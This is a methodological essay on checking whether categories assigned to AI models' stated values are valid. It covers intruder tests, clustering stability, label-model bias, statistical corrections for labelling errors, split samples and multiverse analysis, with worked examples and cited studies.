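Real answers have no known categories, but people can still judge whether the members of a cluster belong together. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested this kind of judgment on topic models, which describe each topic by its most typical words. People saw five of these words and one intruder, and were asked which word did not belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", the intruder is clearly "apple". If the other five words have nothing in common, people can only guess and will be right about one time in six. The study found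 that models which were better at predicting unseen text could produce topics that made less sense to people.

Because human tests take time, many researchers replaced them with automatic *coherence* scores, which rise when a topic's words often occur together in a large collection of text. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with human judgements. One model could score clearly better on the automatic measure when people saw no clear difference between the models.

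*ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) proposes a test that is closer to how researchers use clusters. People read some texts from a cluster, infer the category, and then decide which other texts belong to it. For example, k-means put three of the invented answers, E, F and H, in one cluster. A reader who saw only F and H might infer "dealing with errors", since F asks for more time to check work and H wants people to be told about mistakes. That reader would then reject E, "Do not use me to deceive", showing that the cluster is less unified than it looks.

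Hoyle and Boyd-Graber collected crowdworkers' judgements on two data sets and used them to test whether language models could substitute for human annotators. The best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator, while the usual automatic measures matched human preferences poorly. However, the comparison was with a single annotator, and people differ, so a model that matches one crowdworker on topics may not match several careful readers on values.

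In tests of intent, the result depends on which intruder the researcher chooses. Suppose a cluster called "serve users better" contains A, F and H. Almost anyone would spot C ("Nothing, I am content") as the intruder, because it is the only answer that asks for no change. B is a better choice because it shares its first three words with A but differs in purpose. Readers who think about purpose will pick B, but those who think about topic will find no odd one out, because two answers are about memory and two are about errors. Taking the intruder from the nearest cluster also tests the boundary between the two clusters.

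The intruder test needs a control made of random clusters. The researcher draws answers at random, adds an intruder and gives the set to the same readers. With 60 such sets of six answers, including the intruder, the readers should find about ten intruders by chance, and 16 or more would be unlikely. If they do much better than this, they are using something other than the category to spot the intruder, such as its length.

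Random clusters are also useful for testing names. A model that names clusters will usually produce a name for any group of answers, such as "constructive engagement". If readers think such names fit random groups nearly as well as they fit the real clusters, the published names are too vague to count as findings.

### Stability under resampling

Coherent clusters may still depend on which answers the researcher happened to collect. To check this, a researcher can draw many random subsamples, perhaps 80% of the answers each time, cluster each one and compare how the results group the answers that they share. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well two groupings match by looking at pairs of answers:

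$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{M-E}$$

S is the number of pairs of answers that both groupings place in the same cluster. E is the value of S expected by chance, given the cluster sizes. M is the number of pairs that a grouping places in the same cluster, averaged over the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and a negative score means less agreement than expected by chance.

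The eight invented answers form 28 pairs. The topic grouping (AB, CG, DE, FH) puts four pairs together, and so does the intent grouping (AFH, BD, C, E, G). Only F and H are together in both, so S is 1. E is 4 × 4/28, or 0.57, and M is 4, which gives an index of 0.125. The older, unadjusted Rand index counts every pair on which the groupings agree, including the 21 that both keep apart. It gives 22/28, or 0.79, even though the groupings share only one of their four pairs.

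Methods that use a label model can also give different results between identical runs. Nakashima and colleagues built taxonomies five times from the same 81 software reports, using two methods with five language models each. In TnT-LLM, a language model writes and revises a codebook. Its number of categories varied by one or two between runs, even though they specified how many to make. The human taxonomy had six. CLIMB, which groups embeddings with k-means before a language model writes the categories, gave the same number every time with four of the five language models.

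CLIMB was steadier, but steadiness doesn't guarantee better categories. In the full comparison of eight taxonomies, CLIMB scored nearly a point below the human-made ones on a five-point quality scale, while TnT-LLM scored about the same as them.

Stability may not indicate the right number of clusters (K), even with very large samples. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) examined methods that minimise a total, such as k-means. They found that as samples grow very large, the result is stable if one grouping has a lower total than all the others, and unstable if several tie for the lowest. Neither condition depends on whether K is the true number of groups.

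If three equally large and equally compact groups of answers lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, k-means with K = 2 has to merge two of them. All three ways of doing so are equally good, so different samples give different results, and the researcher can correctly take this instability as a sign that K is wrong. But if one group is slightly further away, merging the other two is the best choice. With enough data, k-means will merge them every time, so the result will be stable even though K is still wrong.

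Clusters can be stable across samples even when the data contain no groups. Suppose each answer has a single score and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K = 2, k-means will cut near 0.5 in every large sample. If the cut falls at 0.49 in one sample and 0.51 in another, only 2% of the answers switch clusters and the adjusted Rand index is about 0.92. A researcher might conclude from that figure that there are two kinds of answer, although the cut only marks the middle of a continuous range.

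Instability is therefore more informative than stability. If the clusters change a lot between samples, readers shouldn't rely much on any one list of categories.

### Agreement with experts' categories

A researcher can also compare categories with ones that someone else made independently. Nakashima and colleagues compared machine-made versions of eight taxonomies with the originals, which researchers had built by hand in seven published software studies. They judged the machine-made versions by ratings of quality, similarity to the human taxonomy, agreement between readers who applied the categories, and cost.

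The measure of similarity needs to be chosen carefully, because a very long list of categories will match almost anything. One score counts how many of the human categories have a close match in the machine-made list. On a taxonomy of problems in quantum computing software, TnT-LLM got 0.962 out of 1 on this score, but its list had about 307 entries on average, while the human one had 92. On a second measure, which also compares how the categories are arranged, TnT-LLM scored only 18 out of 100 for the same taxonomy.

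Three label models independently sorted the original material into the finished categories, and Krippendorff's alpha measured their agreement. At the most detailed level, alpha averaged 0.585 for the human taxonomies. The average ranged from 0.567 to 0.647 for TnT-LLM and from 0.489 to 0.586 for CLIMB, depending on which language model built the taxonomy. The label models applied the machine-made categories about as consistently as the human ones, but all of these averages fall below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667.

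Agreement was higher when the text stated the problem directly than when readers had to infer the cause. In one case, a program had failed because it couldn't connect to a server in time. The human taxonomy had one suitable category, "Timeout Issues". CLIMB had produced both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the label models were split between them. A list of values with both "harm prevention" and "protection from harm" would have the same overlap.

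In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reads records of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps) and produces a list of named failures. They tested the list by having four label models apply it to 117 records that software experts had already labelled. The models' combined judgement agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.725.

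But this figure covers only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system failures. On the experts' 20 detailed categories, kappa was about 0.34. The label models usually identified faulty reasoning, but their labels often differed from the experts' on whether the agent had misunderstood the problem or misread a tool's output. In a study of values, readers could likewise agree strongly that answers were "protective" but disagree about whether they concerned privacy or safety. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which level of the taxonomy it describes.

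The label models had also discussed their labels before the final vote, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The same problem affects the system's check of every new list, which it accepts once four label models, after a similar discussion, reach an average kappa of 0.75 on the broad areas. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that this check shows only that the models can apply the list consistently, not that the list is correct. They use the expert labels to test correctness.

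### Other instruments and new behaviour

If a category measures something real about a model, its results should agree with other measures of the same thing. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*. A researcher might check whether models that often give protective reasons in free text also rate protection highly in a questionnaire and choose protection over speed when the two conflict. Chetvergov and colleagues found that such measures agree only in part. Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, a model that has learned which answers people approve of may give those answers in both interviews and questionnaires.

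A researcher can validate a set of categories by testing whether they help predict new behaviour, which is hard to do by accident. The researcher builds the categories from one set of answers, then uses them unchanged to predict what the model will do in cases not used to build them. The predictions must be better than those made without the categories.

Cemri and colleagues ran several tests of this kind with their lists of failures. One used 17 computer tasks that an agent had attempted five times each, with some successes and some failures. The failed attempts had a median of four listed failures, and the successful ones had three. Picking the attempt with the fewest would succeed 67% of the time, compared with 58% for picking at random, so the categories carried some information about success, but not much.

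In another test, two language models predicted whether an agent's new attempt had succeeded. For each prediction, the model received the full records of earlier attempts, only the list of failures drawn from those records, or neither. The scores below are for tests with 20 earlier attempts and average the accuracy on successes and on failures.

| Task and predicting model | Nothing extra | Full records | List of failures |
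|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.925 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| Computer tasks, smaller model | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.800 |
| Computer tasks, larger model | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.780 |

Cemri and colleagues stress that the short list does as well as the much longer records, or better. On the computer tasks, they found no statistically significant difference between the two. But compared with nothing extra (the first column), the list added at most 0.025 to the score, and it lowered the score on the computer tasks. The list could replace the full records partly because the full records were little help.

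A second control uses categories from the wrong subject. Cemri and colleagues built a larger system for choosing the best of five attempts at computer tasks. With categories made for those tasks, it chose a successful attempt 73.0% of the time for one agent and 72.4% for another. With categories made from mathematics competitions, the figures were 74.2% and 72.4%. They explain that the system also used general clues, such as signs of errors in the record, and could ignore unhelpful categories. Without this control, a reader would have credited the categories with the result.

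When researchers used the lists to improve agents that answer science questions, the list from the matching subject did better than lists from two other subjects. Agents improved with the matching list got 37.8% of the questions right, against 33.3% and 35.6% with the other two. But there were only 40 questions, so the larger gap amounts to fewer than two questions.

The same controls would suit a study of values. Suppose a researcher uses the share of "protective" answers to predict whether a model will refuse a risky request. The prediction should be more accurate than one based on the request alone, and it should become less accurate if the researcher replaces "protective" with a category such as "efficiency". If it doesn't, the model may still have protective values, but the category provides no evidence of them beyond what the request already provides.

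### Can a label model check its own family's categories?

Many of these tests use labelling models, often from the same family as the model that wrote the answers or the categories. A labelling model might favour its own family's wording or make the same mistakes as the other model.

Nakashima and colleagues tested whether label models favoured their own work when rating the quality of taxonomies. For each taxonomy, they compared one label model's rating with the average of the others, then checked whether the gap was different when the model was rating its own work. They found no significant evidence that it was. This is reassuring, but the test can't detect a preference that all the label models share, because it compares each model only with the others.

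The researchers also checked the models' ratings against those of two people. On the first set of taxonomies, the two people agreed with each other at 0.588 on Gwet's measure. Ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with theirs about as well, at 0.519 to 0.711. Agreement was only 0.117 and 0.189 for Mistral Large 3, and slightly worse than chance for Llama 4 Maverick, so the researchers dropped both as judges. If they had chosen judges by reputation instead, some of their quality scores would have been close to meaningless.

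Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use label models from several families. Cemri and colleagues compared a panel of four different models from three companies with a panel of four copies of GPT-5.4. The table shows each panel's kappa with the experts on the three broad areas, by how many members had to report a failure for it to count.

| Members who must report it | Four different models | Four copies of one model |
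|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.682 | 0.625 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.500 | 0.630 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.307 | 0.563 |

In their main text, they cite the first row as a sign that the agreement doesn't depend on habits within one model family. An appendix notes that the result reverses under stricter rules, but that the margins of error overlap. When three members must agree, however, the margins don't overlap (0.236 to 0.380 for the mixed panel and 0.485 to 0.640 for the copies). This is probably because different models detect different failures, so a strict rule throws out many correct reports, while copies mostly repeat each other and lose fewer. The first row alone is therefore weak support for mixed panels.

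When the studied models come from two families, having a model from each family label both families' answers makes the comparison more informative. The invented percentages below show how often each labelling model labels an answer "honesty".

| | Claude's answers | GPT's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as label model | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| GPT as label model | 25% | 21% | 4 points |

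Both label models find more honesty in Claude's answers, but the size of the difference depends on which model is used. People could blindly code some of the answers on which the label models disagree. They should also code some on which the models agree, because any mistakes the models share would be among those answers.

A label model can help check its own model family's categories by finding duplicates, unclear definitions and answers that fit no category. But it can't establish whether the family's way of describing answers is right, because its checks rely on that same way of describing them.

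### Does human coding deserve to be the standard?

Most of these studies treat human labels as correct and count any difference from them as an error. This is easy to defend when people agree, as they did about the German survey answers, but harder when agreement is low, as it was among the six experts, whose alpha was 0.389. Their majority view of an interview is one reasonable reading among several, so a label model that disagrees with it may not be wrong.

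To get a human baseline for judging four language models, Kostina and colleagues compared each expert's top three values with the combined choice of the other experts. They then compared the models' choices with the experts' majority. On average, an expert matched about 1.75 of the three values. The best model, Qwen3, matched 1.70, and the weakest, a small version of DeepSeek, matched 0.75. Picking three of the ten values at random would match 0.9 on average, so even the experts beat chance by less than one value.

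By this standard, Qwen3 is nearly as good as an expert at naming the values, though clearly worse at ranking them. But similar scores can come from different kinds of error. All four models chose "security" much more often than the experts did. When experts disagree because they notice different things, adding experts cancels out some of their errors. If every model overuses "security", adding models won't remove the excess, and a study that used them would report more concern with security than the experts had found. Kostina and colleagues allow that the models might have detected something the experts missed. New experts could test this by judging the passages that led to the label blind.

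Human labels can also be unreliable for practical reasons. Coders get tired, and paid coders may pass the work to a language model, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot. The researcher would then unknowingly be comparing one model's labels with another's.

Still, unlike a label model, people have the authority to say whether a category's name fits, because names like "honesty" and "protective" are ordinary words meant to inform readers. If careful readers mostly don't see honesty in the answers under "honesty", the name is misleading, however consistently a label model applies it. Any one coder's labels can be wrong despite this authority.

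It also suggests keeping the disagreements instead of resolving them all by majority vote. If one careful reader puts 20% of the answers under "honesty" and another puts 35% there, publishing both figures is more informative than publishing a single figure of 27%. The answers that account for the gap are worth printing too, since they show where the two readers' ideas of honesty differ.

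## What goes wrong when category labels are used as data?

Researchers usually count the labels and compare the counts, for example to claim that one model expresses a value more often than another. This comparison can be wrong even if the labeling model is fairly accurate overall, because it may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

### A difference that comes only from labelling errors

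Suppose two studied models, one that writes plainly and one that writes warmly, each express "care for the user" in 10% of their answers. The model that labels the answers catches 80% of those that express care, whichever model wrote them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the plain model's other answers and 15% of the warm model's, because friendly phrasing resembles care. With 1,000 answers from each model, it would flag 125 of the plain model's answers and 215 of the warm model's, although each model expressed care in 100.

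| | Plain model | Warm model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that express care | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Measured rate | 12.5% | 21.5% |

A researcher would report that the warm model expresses care 1.7 times as often, although the true rates are equal. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the gap of 9 percentage points is more than five times its standard error. Collecting more answers would make the false difference look even more certain.

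The error can be reversed if its size is known. The observed rate is made up of true cases that the label model catches and other answers that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{observed}=\text{TPR}\times\theta+\text{FPR}\times(1-\theta)$$

Here θ is the true rate, TPR is the true-positive rate (80%) and FPR is the false-positive rate (5% or 15%). Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

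For the plain model this is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 10%, and for the warm model it is (21.5 − 15)/(80 − 15), also 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Nobody knows the two error rates in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. This sample has to include answers the label model didn't flag, because missed cases can only be among those.

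It also has to cover each studied model separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes error rates estimated for each model from rates shared across models. If we used the average false-positive rate of 10% for both models in the example, the "corrected" figures would be 3.6% for the plain model and 16.4% for the warm one, and the false gap would grow from 9 points to about 13.

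The sample must also be fairly large. If people label 200 random answers from one model, only about 20 will express care, and an estimate of 80% based on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 17 points. The correction is also less precise when the label model is poor at telling the two kinds of answer apart, because the denominator, TPR − FPR, is small. Halving the denominator roughly doubles the margin of error.

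### How often do labels change a study's conclusion?

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of labelling model and prompt leads to a wrong statistical conclusion. The name comes from "p-hacking", trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether sentences in British party manifestos are economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. If the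 conclusions differed at the usual 5% significance threshold, they counted an error.

| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

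The "false difference" column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover hypotheses where they did show one. The overall risk weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally.

The larger models missed far fewer differences than the smallest one, but they produced false differences just as often. Random labels rarely produce false differences, because their errors are equally common in both groups of texts. The models produced them more often, which suggests that their errors often depend on the group, as in the example of the plain and warm models. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

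Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. One combination of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93%, but half of its conclusions were wrong. Conclusions were no more reliable on tasks where human readers agreed more. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where the rate of false differences approached 70%.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the results are nearly the same but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human result is also an estimate, and report that their risk figures changed little when they allowed for this. However, they removed texts on which human readers disagreed. Many answers about values would be texts of this kind, so a study of values could face a higher risk. The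 models that assigned the labels were older ones, such as GPT-4o. Newer models probably label more accurately, but the table gives little reason to expect that better models alone would produce fewer false differences.

A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These rates are high partly because each task had 90 or more combinations, so at least one was usually wrong. But even with only the seven best models, a researcher could create a false difference about 70% of the time, and readers who saw only the chosen combination couldn't tell.

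### Combining many machine labels with a few expert ones

Researchers can correct the overall rate without estimating the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the label model's rate in a large set of answers, then subtract the amount by which it overcounts in a smaller set that experts have also labelled:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-Y_i)$$

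Here f is 1 if the label model flags an answer and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is the expert's label for that answer. N answers have only a machine label, and n have both. Suppose the label model flags 21.5% of 10,000 answers from the warm model. In another 200 answers, it flags 43, while experts find 20 true cases. It overcounts by 23 in 200, or 11.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 21.5 − 11.5, or 10%.

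The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty from both sets:

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The σ² terms are variances. Since N is large, most of the uncertainty comes from how much the label model's errors vary among the n answers that experts labelled.

The method assumes that the expert-labelled answers come from the same distribution as the rest, so experts can't label only the interesting ones. It also assumes that the label model is independent of the expert-labelled answers. If a researcher adjusts the prompt until it works well on those 200 answers, the label model's errors on them will understate its errors elsewhere. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that, under the right conditions, the method keeps false positives at the intended rate, whereas treating predicted labels as true ones generally does not.

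*Design-based supervised learning* is a closely related method from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It replaces every label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde Y_i=g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-g_i)$$

Here g_i is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the machine label and any other useful information. R_i is 1 if an expert labelled the answer and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability that the researcher chooses the answer for expert labelling. The average of the corrected values estimates the proportion. Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression, for example to see whether models express a value more often in some contexts than in others.

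Suppose experts label 200 answers chosen at random from 10,000, so π is 0.02, and g is the machine label. Each error they find then stands for 50 similar errors in the whole collection. The label model flags 2,150 answers. If the experts find 27 wrong flags and 4 missed cases, the corrected total is 2,150 − 50 × 27 + 50 × 4 = 1,000, or 10% again.

Design-based supervised learning requires every answer to have a known, nonzero probability π_i of being selected for expert labeling. These probabilities can differ, so experts can label more of the difficult or flagged answers. If this requirement is met, the estimate is right on average in large samples no matter how biased the machine labels are, although poor labels make it less precise.

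All the corrected estimates centre on the true rate of 10%. If the label model classified 10,000 answers each from the plain and warm models, and experts labelled 200, the margins of error would be roughly as follows.

| Method | Plain model | Warm model |
|---|---|---|
| Label model alone | 12.5% ± 0.6 | 21.5% ± 0.8 |
| Correction using the two error rates | 10% ± 4.6 | 10% ± 7.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 3.6 | 10% ± 5.3 |
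| Expert labels alone | 10% ± 4.2 | 10% ± 4.2 |

The uncorrected rates look the most precise, but their margins of error don't include the true rate. For the warm model, adding 10,000 machine labels makes the estimate worse than using the 200 expert labels alone, because the label model makes so many mistakes on the warm model's answers. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) includes an estimator with an adjustable weight for the machine labels, which can avoid this loss. With the best weights, the margins would be about 3.1 points for the plain model and 3.7 for the warm one, a modest improvement over expert labels alone given the 10,000 machine labels added.

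Real data show a similar pattern. Egami and colleagues estimated the share of texts in various categories across 17 collections, using 100 expert labels for each collection. In a misinformation detection test, the label model was right about 77.6% of the texts, but its estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true figure less than 1% of the time. With design-based supervised learning, the intervals contained it 96.2% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for expert labels alone. In a toxic text detection test, where the label model was right only 56.6% of the time, design-based supervised learning reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points with expert labels alone to 4.9.

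### Which remedies worked best?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies for the errors they had found. The remedies varied in how the researcher chose texts for people to label, how the researcher chose the labeling model, and whether the analysis used only human labels or added machine labels, with or without a correction.

Mixing human and machine labels without a correction produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Using only 100 human labels reduced this rate to around 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrected methods missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

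That drawback comes mostly from reporting margins of error accurately. If two models' true rates were 10% and 14%, 200 expert labels for each would rarely be enough to detect the difference. Using uncorrected machine labels would make it easier to find a difference, whether or not one existed.

The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels. Choosing the label model that did best on the hand-labelled texts lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as many expert labels as possible before investing in better label models. If researchers studying values can't collect 1,000 expert labels for each model they compare, a correction is still useful, but they should expect to detect only fairly large differences.

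### Finding categories and testing them on the same answers

The corrections so far assume that the categories already exist. But researchers often find the categories in the same answers they then use to test a claim about those categories, which introduces another kind of error.

If a researcher compares two random halves of one model's answers on 40 categories, about two categories will differ significantly by chance at a 5% threshold. If the researcher can also merge, split and rename categories after seeing the results, even more differences will appear. Each difference can have a convincing explanation, because people are good at seeing meaning in patterns.

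Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) describe a deeper problem in *How to make causal inferences using texts*. In their example, two of the four people in an experiment receive a treatment. With the treatment, persons 1 and 2 would write about candidates' morals, and persons 3 and 4 about polarisation. Without it, persons 1 and 2 would write about taxes, and persons 3 and 4 about immigration.

| Who receives the treatment | Categories the researcher finds |
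|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | morals, immigration |
| Persons 1 and 3 | morals, taxes, polarisation, immigration |
| Persons 3 and 4 | taxes, polarisation |

The categories depend on who happened to receive the treatment. If the researcher repeated the experiment, they might measure the effect on different things, so the usual idea of how much an estimate would vary between repetitions no longer makes sense. The same could happen in a test of whether a system prompt changes a model's values, if the researcher builds the categories from the answers being compared.

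A *split sample* solves this. The researcher randomly divides the answers into two parts, uses the first to find, name and check the categories, and then makes no further changes to the codebook. The researcher uses the second part only once, to test the claim. They can try as many categories as they like in the first part, because a pattern that arose there by chance is unlikely to appear again in the second.

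The rule against changing the codebook can force researchers to repeat a study. Egami and colleagues ran an experiment on how a person's criminal history affects the punishment people want for illegal entry to the United States. They had labelled the reasons people gave in the first half of the data as about prison, deportation or permission to stay, but some reasons in the second half didn't fit these labels. Changing the labels then would have defeated the purpose of splitting the data, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 new participants. This time, two of the researchers labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before opening the second half.

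Splitting also leaves fewer answers for the test, and halving the number of answers makes margins of error about 1.4 times as wide. This matters less when studying language models than when studying people, because a researcher can usually get new answers from a model. But new answers to the same questions test only whether the result holds for those questions, so a claim about how a model answers in general needs new questions too.

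*What Were They Thinking?* (Denney, 2026) shows how easily discovery and testing can overlap. People in South Korea and Taiwan chose between descriptions of immigrants and explained their choices. The first codebook's civic commitment category also included speaking the language and having lived in the country. A topic model then showed that when a description mentioned the immigrant's social integration, explanations mentioned these two subjects less often and community engagement more often. Denney moved language and residence into a separate category and used label models to test whether mentioning social integration increased civic reasoning.

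The new category makes more sense, since volunteering and speaking a language are different things. But the researcher also removed the part that was moving in the opposite direction, which would make the expected effect larger. The researcher seems to have used the same answers to decide on the change and to test it. If so, the agreement between the topic model and the label models is weaker evidence than it looks.

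Splitting the sample doesn't correct labelling errors. If the label model mislabels warmth as care in the first half, it will do the same in the second, and the false difference between the plain and warm models will appear in both halves.

### Multiverse analysis and preregistration

Even with fixed categories, researchers have to choose a label model, a prompt and a way to handle unclear answers. A *multiverse analysis* repeats the study with every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Three label models, four prompts, two embedding models and five cluster counts would give 120 versions. The researchers might report that one model expressed protective values more often than another in 112 of them, with a median difference of 3 points and a range from −1 to 9.

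This gives readers much more information than a single figure of 6 points would. Denney did a small version with six label models, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o-mini, and all six agreed on the direction of every effect. Here the disagreements would be more informative than the agreement. The versions use the same answers and may share mistakes, such as confusing warmth with care, so if 112 of 120 versions point the same way, that doesn't mean the result has a 93% chance of being true.

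Someone also has to decide which versions are defensible. A researcher could add many similar prompts that favour one result, or leave out a label model that doesn't. *Preregistration* limits this by having the researcher publish these choices before seeing the results. For a study of values, the plan would name the label models, prompts, settings, codebook, comparisons to test and rule for excluding answers.

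Preregistering a single version of the analysis keeps researchers from picking the best result, but it can hide how much the result depends on their choices. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering a set of models and prompts and reporting the results from all of them. Researchers who want to see some data before registering a plan can split the sample, explore the first part freely, and register the codebook and analysis before opening the second.

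### What if the experts are wrong?

All the corrections treat the expert labels as the truth, which is disputable for a value such as care. The codebook in the example may say that an answer expresses care only if it shows concern for the user's interests. Someone else could argue that a warm tone itself expresses care. Under that person's codebook, many of the answers counted as the label model's false positives would be correct, and the warm model really would express care more often.

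The correction can't settle this argument because it takes the codebook as given. It estimates the rate that the experts would have found if they had applied their codebook to every answer, so it only repairs errors relative to that codebook. In an early version of their paper on causal inference, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argue that there is "no single correct" codebook, much as Hennig does for clusters. They compare choosing a codebook with using gross domestic product to measure the economy. Readers can still ask how well the chosen measure fits the claim, even though no measure is the correct one.

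The corrections may even make this problem harder to notice, because a few expert labels have so much influence. When experts label 200 of 10,000 answers, changing 10 of those 200 labels moves the corrected rate by 5 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues discuss "annotator hacking", in which a researcher chooses coders or instructions to get a desired result. They think the cost of human labelling makes this impractical at scale. But a correction needs only a few hundred labels, and a researcher could afford to have several people label those answers and keep the set that gives the desired result.

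A researcher can reduce this risk by publishing the expert-labelled answers and repeating the correction with a rival codebook. If the warm model's rate is 10% under one codebook and 20% under the other, collecting more labels won't settle which codebook to use.
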